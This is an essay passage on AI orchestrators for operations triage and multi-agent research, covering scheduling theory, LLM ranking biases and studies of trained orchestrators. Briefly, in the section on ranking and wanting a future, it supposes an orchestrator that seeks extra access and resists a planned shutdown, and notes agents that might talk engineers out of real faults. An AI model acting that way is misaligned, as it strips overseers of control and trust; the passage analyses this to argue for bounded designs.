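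The dispatcher in this system resembles Symphony's. It watches the ticket queues and starts one agent session per ticket. The agent makes the judgments within its session, where it can consult 107 written playbooks and an archive of earlier investigations. For the most ambiguous decisions, it asks models from three providers and looks for more evidence if they disagree. That seems wiser than the self-review that did so badly in the security study, although Somarouthu doesn't compare the two.

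The team gives the agent read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. An engineer decides what happens after the diagnosis, and engineers review the new playbooks that the agent drafts. Somarouthu reports that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read information, and argues that the team can put controls on the rest. This is reassuring about accidental damage but less relevant to wrongly dismissed problems, because an agent doesn't need write access to convince a tired engineer that a real fault is harmless.

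Of the four levels, the Kiro agent works mainly at judging cases. It also helps change rules, under supervision, because its playbooks shape later investigations and it corrects documentation that misled it. Somarouthu admits that this process has gone wrong, and that the system for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. The agent doesn't search unprompted; an alarm or a ticket starts it.

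A fast diagnosis can be wrong, and a correct one may rest on too little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven language models on 754 reproducible cloud failures. The best accuracy was 78 percent on one application and 68 percent on the other. In about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. An engineer who reads only the final diagnosis could easily assume that the cause had been confirmed.

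LaunchDarkly, a company that sells tools for controlling software releases, gives its agents more room. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor*, published in September 2026, describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed code change "without routine human intervention":

1. The triage agent investigates each alert and posts a summary. If it decides with medium or high confidence that the incident is real and actionable, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker.
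2. The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and call a person.
3. The implementation agent makes the change and asks the engineer on duty to review it.

The triage agent also relies mainly on case-by-case judgment, but its judgment has more authority than the Kiro agent's. When it opens a ticket, two other agents start work, and a person may not see the issue until the code is ready for review.

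The validator helps guard against false alarms, but it can't do much about wrongly dismissed alerts because it only receives those for which the triage agent opened a ticket. In the shop, a perfect validator could raise the share of justified work from 62 percent to 100 percent without recovering any of the four lost problems. LaunchDarkly's agent posts a summary of each alert it investigates, including those it doesn't pursue, so people can object if they read the summaries.

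According to Plushcap's *Stories from the Factory Floor*, a summary of LaunchDarkly's post, the agents still have difficulty telling a real defect from a "flaky" test that fails now and then for no good reason. Fixed code, not a model, recognizes repeated alerts so that they don't produce duplicate tickets. A longer-term aim is for the system to assess spikes in errors before they page anyone. The agent would then look at signals before the existing paging rule had selected them, which is a step towards unprompted search. The company has apparently taken that step elsewhere already, since on 11 September it advertised an account of four other agents that found "a week's worth of bugs nobody had noticed".

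Other companies let AI do less. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* quotes Junghun Kim, an engineer at the game publisher Krafton, who says AI "can still make wrong judgments during incidents". Krafton therefore uses it to help people investigate and write reports, but doesn't let it take critical actions that would be hard to undo.

### Why importance depends on the whole shop

An alarm fires when a metric crosses a threshold, but the facts that determine whether this matters are usually not in the alarm itself. Somarouthu notes that a single dip in availability could come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a faulty software release or a badly set alarm, and that the evidence for each is in a different place. In one case, an alarm looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 percent of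 the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. To do this, it had to know how the service was divided up.

Tsegai and colleagues similarly argue that some security alerts remain ambiguous until the investigator knows an account's role, a machine's purpose or the approved maintenance schedule. For example, a large download could be a backup or a theft.

The judge also needs to know what the owners care about. Suppose the shop's payment page stops working for blind customers who use screen readers. Sales fall by 0.3 percent, well within the normal variation. Some owners would want staff woken to fix this, because it shuts people out and may be illegal, and others would leave it until Monday. A page that fails half the time, on the other hand, may not matter if it sells a product that the company will withdraw tomorrow. The judge can't decide either case from the logs alone. The orchestrator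 needs to make still finer distinctions when it ranks the problems it has accepted.

Improving an orchestrator's triage naturally leads to broadening its knowledge. To reduce false alarms, engineers connect it to the release schedule, then the customer database, then the company's plans. Each connection makes a class of mistakes less likely, and the orchestrator ends up with something close to a working model of the business.

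A supporter of Drexler's services model could reasonably reply that a triage system, like his translation system, could know a great deal and still only answer "task" or "no task". It might not even need that much knowledge in one place if people write the relevant facts into tables.

There is evidence that this works for familiar problems. In Canale's simulation, detection rules with access to tables of staff schedules, devices and software builds caught 69 percent of attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. A tuned version learned which rules kept firing on harmless activity and suppressed them. This cut false alarms to 62 a day, while the share of attacks caught fell only to 60 percent. Neither version used a language model. In the security study, Qwen3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1 on a 300-alert subset when both ran inside AIDA, which suggests that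 good triage doesn't always require a very large model.

A classifier can learn some of the owners' concerns in the same way. Atlassian's *How 24 Hour Fitness transformed IT operations*, a software vendor's account of a customer, describes engineers marking alerts as signal or noise. These labels train a model to sort later alerts, which it can do without understanding why the gym chain cares about one failure and not another.

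Much of the remaining work may not require judgment. Metaview's *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability* argues that triage at the company, which makes recruiting software, was almost entirely data gathering. Engineers spent 30 to 45 minutes per incident collecting logs and records, and usually found the cause quickly once they had them. Metaview gave the data gathering to an AI agent. Explain Analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent* proposes a simpler design in which scripts run a fixed set of queries and a language model summarizes the results once for the person on duty. The alert's severity determines which queries the scripts may run, so the model does not choose where to look or what to dismiss.

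However, Metaview also says that the gathering required institutional knowledge of how the systems connect, which the company had to write into its agent's playbooks. Similarly, Krafton's average time to detect an incident fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and Kim credits the platform that people built, which includes data on code ownership and incident severity, rather than the AI. This knowledge can be stored outside the orchestrator, but people have to supply it and keep it current.

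The reply is much weaker for unfamiliar problems. In Canale's tests, tuning the rules removed two thirds of their ability to catch new types of attack. The complete system, which combined tuned rules with a language model, caught about 60 percent of attacks of familiar types and 17 percent of attacks of types left out of the tuning. Labels from engineers have the same weakness, because they reflect what mattered when they were made. If the owners start to care about screen readers, the classifier will keep dismissing complaints about them until engineers mark enough of those complaints as signal, and engineers can't mark alerts that the classifier has hidden.

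A narrow classifier therefore needs a third answer for alarms it doesn't recognize, and a person or another system has to judge those alarms. If 3 percent of the shop's 1,000 daily alarms are unfamiliar, that is 30 a day, more than the number of real problems. A person can read 30 alarms a day, but probably can't read the overnight ones as they arrive. If the company sends them to a language model instead, the model will be judging the cases that require the most knowledge of the shop and its owners and that have the fewest past examples to test it on.

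## How an orchestrator ranks problems of different kinds

Once triage has accepted several problems, they compete for the same workers. Smith's rule, a result in scheduling theory from the 1950s, gives an exact answer for the simplest version of this situation.

### Smith's rule

Suppose the shop has one worker that can do any job, but only one at a time. Each job has a duration and a weight, which is the penalty for leaving it unfinished for one more hour. The total penalty for a schedule is the sum of each job's weight times its finishing time in hours. Smith's rule minimizes this total by ordering the jobs from highest to lowest weight divided by duration.

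| Job | Hours | Weight | Weight ÷ hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken help page | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B: failing payments | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| C: slow product pages | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

The rule gives the order B, C, A. The worker finishes these jobs after 4, 6 and 7 hours, so the weighted sum of the finishing times is 12×4 + 5×6 + 2×7 = 92. Doing the shortest job first (A, C, B) would give 2×1 + 5×3 + 12×7 = 101.

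Swapping two neighboring jobs in a schedule shows why the rule works. The job that moves forward lowers the total by its weight times the other job's duration, and the job that moves back raises the total by its weight times the first job's duration. The swap lowers the total overall only if the job moving forward has the higher ratio of weight to duration. When no swap of neighbors would lower the total, the jobs are in descending order of that ratio.

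The sorting takes one line of code and involves no judgment, so whoever sets the weights decides what the shop works on. If somebody cuts B's weight from 12 to 6, the order becomes C, A, B, and nobody starts on the failing payments for three hours. Payments go first at any weight above 10 and last at any weight below 8, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much. In a queue that never empties, a job with a low enough weight never gets done.

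The durations are estimates too. If the shop estimated that B would take seven hours, B would go last even with a weight of 12. The shop can improve its duration estimates by seeing how long each job took, but it never observes what a job's weight should have been.

### Three sources of weights

*People can fix the weights.* The shop's owners might write a table that gives failing payments a weight of 12, slow pages 5 and a broken help page 2. Security teams use a more elaborate method for software vulnerabilities. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes a decision tree from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. An analyst answers questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, and the tree converts the answers into a priority label.

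A language model can answer the questions while people keep control of the tree. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested this with four models, twelve prompt styles and 384 real vulnerabilities. They ran the models' answers through the tree and compared the resulting labels with those that CISA's records implied. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. All four tended to exaggerate urgency, and for three of them the overly urgent labels outnumbered the correct ones. These were cheap or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may well do better.

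The models had the most trouble judging how much a flaw would harm an organization's mission and people's wellbeing. The best score on this question was 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for whether attackers were using the flaw. CISA's records don't answer the harm question because the answer depends on the organization, so the researchers invented three organizations, including a power plant and a leisure center. People also disagree about scores that are supposed to apply to any organization. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions one flaw that two databases rate 8.8 and 5.5 out of 10.

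*A model can predict the weights from past human choices.* If the shop's engineers nearly always repaired payments before slow pages, a model can infer that payments matter more. A common method gives every kind of problem a score, chosen so that a larger gap between two scores means a more predictable choice. Smith's rule can't use these scores as weights, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, but using the new scores as weights would change the ratios for A, B and C to 102, 28 and 52.5, and payments would drop from first place to last. To get usable weights, the shop would need to learn from choices that also involved different durations, or ask people directly how many times worse one problem is than another. The model will also learn the engineers' bad habits, such as always helping the loudest manager first.

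*The orchestrator can estimate the weights from expected consequences.* It forecasts how much damage each problem will do per hour if it waits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested a related idea with a single agent and 48 tasks. The agent had 216 attempts, enough for eight on half of the tasks and one on each of the others. Giving the extra attempts to the tasks with the worst predicted consequences led to less harmful failures than allocating them by difficulty. In a larger test with a stricter judge, the gain was 8.7 percent, while allocating by the tasks' priority gained 13.5 percent. The researchers had to assign a level of harm to each failure to score the results, so the experiment shows that forecasts help once somebody has decided what counts as harmful.

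The shop's fixed table puts payments and page speed on one scale, but people made that comparison and the orchestrator only reads the numbers. Suppose the table has no row for the screen-reader fault on the payment page. An orchestrator that can rank this fault against slow product pages without asking anyone has a common measure of value for different kinds of task. If it predicts human choices, it borrows that measure from the engineers, who can tell it whether it guessed their choice correctly. If it works from consequences, it needs its own exchange rates, such as how many lost sales are as bad as an hour in which blind customers cannot buy anything. Developers can set some of these rates in advance, but the model will still use a rate where nobody has set one. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets one in advance by defining an orchestrator's objective as success minus a chosen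 multiple of cost.

A test about charity provides good evidence of this. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. Although the instructions did not mention blame, people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received on average $469 more than people whose own choices had caused theirs. People with a stigmatized problem, such as heavy drinking, received $795 more if they had started to put it right. These differences were consistent across models and match what surveys find about human attitudes. Many people would therefore approve of them, but a charity that used such a model would be applying a policy on blame that it had not chosen.

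### What the simple rule leaves out

Smith's rule assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, that all jobs are ready to start, and that no new ones arrive. For an online shop, all three are false on most days.

*Deadlines.* Suppose a disk will be full in five hours and clearing it takes one hour. Waiting costs nothing until then, so the job's weight would be zero if it were based on the current cost per hour. The rule would put the disk last, and the worker would finish clearing it three hours too late. The best schedule that meets the deadline is payments, disk, slow pages, help page. This raises the cost of the other three jobs from 92 to 99, which is worth it if a full disk would take down the shop. When many jobs have both weights and deadlines, no known method finds the best order quickly in every case, so schedulers use approximations.

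*Dependencies.* If the payment repair must wait for a one-hour database upgrade, the scheduler has to treat the two as one five-hour job with weight 12. The upgrade has no weight of its own and would go last if ranked alone. The combined job has a ratio of 2.4, so the slow pages, at 2.5, now narrowly go first.

*Interruption.* Three hours into the payment repair, a new fault appears with weight 20 and a duration of two hours, giving it a ratio of 10. The repair started with a ratio of 3, but it has only one hour left, so its ratio is now 12 and the worker should finish it. A scheduler needs an estimate of the remaining work to get this right, and a worker's mid-job estimate may be poor.

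The help page has a ratio of 2, so it will stay broken forever if jobs with higher ratios keep arriving. This problem is called starvation, and the usual remedy is aging, which raises a job's weight the longer it waits. If the weight grew by 10 percent a day, the help page would overtake a new payment fault after five days. The growth rate is another value judgment, since it determines how long the shop may neglect a small problem.

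*Investigation.* Suppose the payment alarm is as likely to be wrong as right. Either payments are failing, at a cost of 24 an hour, or the monitoring program has miscounted and there is nothing to repair. The average weight is still 12, and starting the four-hour repair at once still has an expected cost of 92. A 15-minute check that settled the question would reduce this to about 83, because half the time the worker could skip the repair. An hour-long check would raise it to 97. Checking first lowers the expected cost only if the check takes less than about 44 minutes.

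People can write deadlines and aging rates into a table in advance, but the work left on a half-finished repair and the chance that an alarm is false have to be estimated at the time. At night, a language model probably makes those estimates, so they may determine much of the ranking even at a company that sets every weight by hand.

### How consistently language models rank tasks

Apart from ties, a sorting program ranks tickets the same way whatever order they arrive in. A language model's ranking often depends on that order, and repeating the same question won't reveal this. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 comparisons of two statements, unchanged, with a model called JEV, which picked the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the order of the two statements, the winner changed in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another. Twenty jobs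 make 190 pairs, so at a similar rate, about 17 of the shop's comparisons would depend on which ticket came first. The shop can ask about each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, but ranking 20 jobs this way takes 380 requests.

Showing the model the whole list at once takes only one request. However, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that the arbitrary order of the list can change both the full ranking and the model's preference between two particular items. Such a ranking can still score well on the usual quality measures, so a good score doesn't show that the ranking is stable.

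Order can still affect the ranking when each item is scored separately, because the scoring instructions have an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked answers by their scores on a written rubric, once with the rubric in a fixed order and once with the order balanced. Even for the model with the least bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases.

Adding an irrelevant option can also shift a choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an option plainly worse than another on the list routinely changes the odds between the original options. In the shop, a trivial new ticket could affect whether payments or the disk went first. This cannot happen under Smith's rule with fixed weights, because each job's ratio depends only on that job.

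The form of the question also affects the result. Lukk varied the names on otherwise similar requests to suggest different ethnic groups. Models slightly favored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones when rating requests one at a time, but Asian applicants came out slightly behind when models ranked requests side by side. The effects were tiny (less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and less than a tenth of a rank), but a company that tested only the ratings would draw the wrong conclusion about the rankings. Most models also divided money equally when the requests differed only in the name. The average gap between white and other applicants grew from $36 to $121 when other details varied too, so a fairness test that changes only the name can miss most of the effect.

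An engineer who shortens an orchestrator's answers to save money might change its priorities without knowing it. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models assigned tasks to the members of a group. When the researchers forced the models to give shorter answers, the assignments became more efficient and less equal.

Models have difficulty dividing a limited budget even when there is no dispute about how much each problem is worth. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, six problems at a time in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each problem was worth one point, and all six shared one budget, set at either 20 or 80 percent of what the model used without a limit. In the version without tools, all six models in the main comparison did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels,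 although the order was random. With the 20 percent budget, models used between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 16.7 percent. The models seem to have spent their budget largely in the order the problems appeared.

Wang and colleagues compare these results with the best allocation they could construct from the same model's attempts at single problems. The constructed allocation matched or beat the model's own in all 72 comparisons, but it relied on knowing how each problem had gone, which no scheduler knows beforehand. In a fairer test, three of the models had tools, the tight budget and a fixed rule to try every problem once before taking a second step on any of them. A second version of the rule also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer.

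At least one version beat the model's own allocation in six of nine combinations of model and subject, which is no better than chance when there are two alternatives to one. The programming results are more convincing because both versions helped all three models. With the simpler rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.6 correct answers out of six to 4.1. In the other subjects the rules sometimes hurt, and one model's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works in programming because running the code quickly shows whether an approach is promising. Many of the shop's repairs can also be checked quickly, so a few lines of scheduling code might allocate effort better than the model would.

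The largest samples for measuring agreement with experts come from emergency medicine, where hospitals record how urgent staff judged each case to be. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) drew on 228,104 visits by children for *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* and asked GPT-5-mini which of two patients was more urgent. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did better when the difference in urgency was larger. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' decisions with doctors' decisions on 39,375 patients in Greece. The best two models assigned the same urgency level as the doctors in 61.7 percent of cases, and GPT-5 Instant did much worse.

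*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports a smaller test, in which six models reached 89 percent accuracy on 50 written cases. They generally recognized the patients who needed immediate care, who made up half of the cases, but more often confused those who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. This weakness matters for ranking the shop's problems, because most of the queue consists of lesser ones, and the shop hardly needs a model to put a dead payment page first. The doctors also compared patients on a single scale of urgency, whereas the shop has to compare lost sales with slow pages and excluded customers.

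There is less research on ranking software problems. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, seven of which dealt with prioritization. None of the 23 included a controlled comparison with human analysts' decisions. The case for letting a model set priorities in a software business therefore rests mostly on tests of easier or related tasks.

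### Ranking a queue and wanting a future

One objection is that there was never a real distinction between a simple scheduler and an agent. Any system that chooses consistently behaves as if it were maximizing some function, so a script that applies Smith's rule has a utility function, just as a unified agent would, and trying to keep utility functions out of the orchestrator is pointless.

The first part is true. The script picks the order with the lowest total of weight times finishing time, so it maximizes the negative of that total. But this is a function over queue entries, and its only inputs are the numbers on the tickets. A preference about the future state of the world would depend on whether customers can pay. The mathematics of consistent choice covers both cases, so we can learn little about either from it. Drexler notes that even trivial agents can satisfy the standard conditions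 for rationality.

The difference shows when a ticket is outdated or missing. If the payment fault clears up by itself but its ticket stays open, the script still sends the worker to payments first, whereas a system that preferred working payments would cancel the job. If payments will fail tomorrow because a security certificate expires, and nobody has filed a ticket, the script does nothing. A system with a preference about payments would have a reason to renew the certificate, to ask for the access it needs to do so, and perhaps to resist a shutdown planned for tonight. The script's function provides no reason for any of these actions because it only orders the tickets it already has.

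An orchestrator that estimates weights from consequences falls between the two. It has to rank future states of the world to work out the weights, even if it can only use them to reorder a queue.

Language models seem to have such rankings. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of states of the world. The larger the model, the better a single utility function described its choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings motivate anything. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

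Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a simple appeal to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could notice it. The stakes had some effect, because models did worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. But the models' detailed rankings made no measurable difference to how well they worked.

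This is decent evidence that a consistent ranking need not come with a hidden drive to bring about the top outcome. It is less reassuring about orchestrators, because their rankings directly decide which job gets a worker, whereas in the experiment a ranking could affect the work only by acting as a motive. If a model gives too little weight to customers who use screen readers, their problems will wait longer even if the model has no drive to delay them. But if it can only reorder jobs that others have put in the queue, it can't pursue an outcome for which nobody has filed a ticket.

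## Delegation and stopping in trained orchestrators

An orchestrator that can only reorder a queue depends on someone else to fill it, but the language-model orchestrators that AI companies describe write the tasks themselves. A person supplies a goal, and the model decides which tasks would achieve it, which workers should do them and when the goal has been met.

### The loop in Anthropic's research system

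A well-documented example is the research feature of Claude, which answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that directs several subagents, in roughly these steps:

1. Read the goal. The lead agent judges what the user wants and how hard the question is. It saves its plan separately, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.
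2. Write subtasks. It divides the question into parts that subagents can research independently.
3. Choose workers. It decides how many subagents to start and what role each will have.
4. Pass context. Each subagent gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task.
5. Merge results. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings, which the lead agent combines.
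6. Continue or finish. If the lead agent thinks something is missing, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise another agent adds citations and the user gets the report.

Each step can go wrong. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Telling three of the shop's workers to "look into payments" would probably cause similar problems.

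Early versions also had trouble finishing. They started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and kept going when they already had enough results. Anthropic found that agents were bad at judging how much effort a question deserved, so it wrote guidelines into the prompt. Under these guidelines, a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might take more than ten subagents. The model still has to classify each question itself.

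The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal evaluation. This is a relative figure, so if Opus 4 alone had scored 40, the system would have scored about 76. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one at a time and failed, while the lead agent split up the list and succeeded.

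However, the system also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 90.2 percent gain came from coordination and how much from using more tokens. Some of the gain may be hard to get with a single agent, because it eventually fills its context window, while each subagent has its own.

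### Training on the final result

Anthropic improved its orchestrator mainly by rewriting prompts, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in plain English, the assigned worker's number, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may read. The last worker's answer becomes the system's answer.

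The reward is 0 if a program can't read the plan, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. For each question, the Conductor writes 64 plans, and training compares each plan's reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 64 plans are readable, and 16 lead to the right answer and 48 to a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so A is about +1.7 for each successful plan and −0.6 for each failed one. Training then makes the text of the successful plans more likely and that of the failed ones less likely.

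This reward doesn't specify how to orchestrate, so training strengthens any choice that tends to make plans succeed. That could be sending the programming to GPT-5, writing clearer instructions, adding a check, or giving a hint about the solution. Reinforcement learning can therefore add several skills in one training run without anybody proposing them, whereas engineers in the shop added judgment to the dispatcher one piece at a time, each for a reason somebody could have questioned.

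Nielsen and colleagues found that early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible instructions but didn't ask workers to check each other. By the end, it was using planners, having workers share their reasoning, and ordering checks and revisions. On programming problems, it came to use Gemini and Claude as planners and GPT-5 to write the final code. It also learned to use one or two steps for factual questions and often three or four for programming, although the reward did not penalize long plans.

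An orchestrator can only learn skills that its output can express, so developers can restrict it fairly simply by limiting that output. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a much narrower policy for planning problems written in a formal language. At each step, the policy names one of 21 agents. It learns from earlier runs whose final plans a checking program accepted. This treats every choice in a successful run as correct, including any that contributed nothing. Because the policy can only name agents, it can get better at choosing them but can't learn to write persuasive or unusually detailed instructions.

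The Conductor experiments tested a similar restriction, in which the Conductor still chose the workers and their order but every worker got the same instruction, "Solve the user question." Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, dropped from 64.3 to 58.6. On three tests with mostly short questions, the drop was less than one point. The restriction therefore lowered scores only slightly when the user's question already made a good instruction, and more when the task had many requirements.

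### Delegate or finish

AOrchestra, the system that Ruan and colleagues built, restricts its orchestrator in another way. The orchestrator has only two actions:

Delegate(I, C, T, M) or Finish(y)

Finish(y) ends the work and returns the answer y. Delegate creates a subagent from four parts: an instruction I that includes the success criteria, the context C, a set of tools T, and the model M that will do the work. The orchestrator can't run commands, open web pages or edit files itself.

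To find out why payments are failing, the shop's orchestrator might specify:

- *Instruction*: identify the software change that caused the failures, and name the evidence.
- *Context*: the error messages and last night's release notes.
- *Tools*: read-only access to the logs and the history of changes.
- *Model*: a cheap one, since the search is probably simple.

This is close to the definition of a bounded task, and a person could inspect all four parts before the subagent starts. But the orchestrator fills them in. It has no tool for deleting files, but it can create a subagent with one if the system offers it.

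Choosing the context also takes some understanding of the task. Ruan and colleagues tested how context affects subagents' performance on 50 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on practical questions that require searching, reading files and using tools. Subagents that received only an instruction got 43 questions right. When they received everything the orchestrator had seen, they got 42 right, apparently because irrelevant material distracted them. When the orchestrator selected the context, they got 48 right.

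The objective mentioned earlier, success minus λ times cost, implies a stopping rule. If success counts as 1 and λ is 0.5 per dollar, a 20-cent subagent lowers the objective by 0.1, so it is worth starting only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without this formula. It learned to imitate about 2,000 runs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, including the decisions to finish. After training, it got more answers right, but it also made 56 percent more attempts, and its average cost per question rose from 36 to 68 cents. It seems to have learned from Gemini to keep trying, but not to judge whether another attempt was worth the money.

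A separate experiment took cost into account by having another model repeatedly rewrite the orchestrator's prompt based on its results and spending. Accuracy on GAIA's 165 questions rose from 72.1 to 75.2 percent, or five more correct answers, and the average cost fell from 70 to 57 cents.

### Small orchestrators and larger workers

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that works in rounds. In each round, the orchestrator sets a milestone, divides it into subtasks, records which subtasks depend on others, and assigns the subtasks to workers. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then reads the combined result and either sets another milestone or answers the question.

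To judge a single decision, the training returns to the same point in a run, tries alternatives, and continues each one to the end. If k of a decision's n continuations succeed, its reward for performance is

R = 1 − B(k+1, 2n−k+2) / B(k+1, n−k+1)

where B is the beta function from probability theory. R estimates the probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in n attempts. One success in two attempts gives 0.80, and two in four gives 0.92, so the same success rate earns more when there is more evidence for it. Smaller rewards encourage cheap decisions and plans that can actually run. The second of these matters a lot, since only 60 percent of the plans were executable when Liu and colleagues removed it, compared with 95 percent in the full system.

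The table gives the main results for the three trained orchestrators. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and the companies don't disclose the sizes of their commercial models.

| Trained orchestrator | Workers | Test | Best competing score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor, 7B | Open models of 27B to 32B and three commercial models | Average of four tests | 67.6 | 72.4 |
| AOrchestra, 8B | Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 66.1 | 68.5 |
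| E3-Orch, 7B | Open models of 7B | GAIA | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| E3-Orch, 7B | GPT-5-mini | GAIA | 43.1 | 45.7 |

The Conductor's closest competitor was Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone with five times the usual output limit. For AOrchestra, it was OpenHands, an open platform for AI agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash. For E3-Orch, it was MAS-Orchestra, another trained orchestrator, using the same workers as E3-Orch. AOrchestra and E3-Orch used different workers and tools, so their GAIA scores are not comparable.

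The Conductor is about a quarter the size of its open workers and probably far smaller than the commercial ones. This supports Drexler's view that a coordinator needs little of its specialists' knowledge. The Conductor avoids the difficulty of checking expert work by assigning the check to another worker.

<br>

The Conductor's advantage depends heavily on how much reasoning its workers are allowed. For the score in the table, each worker could write at most 4,096 tokens, and the commercial models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Under those limits, the Conductor beat the best single worker by 8.2 points. On the same four tests without the limits, it averaged 80.5 and GPT-5 alone averaged 79.4, a gap of 1.1 points. Most of the benefit of coordination seems to have come from making up for reasoning that the limits prevented. AOrchestra's lead is also small, at four questions (68.5 against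 66.1 percent).

### What a stronger orchestrator adds

The cleanest test would change the orchestrator while keeping the workers and the budget the same. None of these three studies quite does this, but Ruan and colleagues come close. They tried several orchestrators on GAIA with Gemini 3 Flash as the worker throughout:

| Orchestrator | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single agent) | 49.1% | $0.07 |
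| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

Better orchestrators also spent more, so higher spending explains part of the 23-point gap between the weakest and strongest orchestrators. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 11.5 points higher than the trained small model and cost only 16 percent more. This suggests that a good part of its advantage came from better decisions.

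The single agent spent less than a tenth as much as the best orchestrated system. If it gets three attempts and any correct one counts, its score rises to 66.1 percent, for about 21 cents. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, three attempts by the single agent matched one AOrchestra run at 82 percent. Repeated attempts only help if there is a way to identify which one succeeded. Software tests can often do this, but research questions usually have no equivalent check.

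In E3-Orch, a larger orchestrator improved every result. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters, apparently with the same 7-billion-parameter workers, raised the average over seven tests from 41.6 to 45.4. Keeping the larger orchestrator and replacing the workers with GPT-5-mini raised it to 70.2. These results show that good orchestration can't make up for workers that are unable to do the job, but not that workers matter more in general, because the workers were upgraded much more than the orchestrator was.

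Some orchestration skills seem to need less capability than others. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a Conductor with 3 billion parameters, and it learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger Conductor did better on programming, which they attribute to its better instructions. A small model may therefore be enough for a company that only needs help choosing workers.

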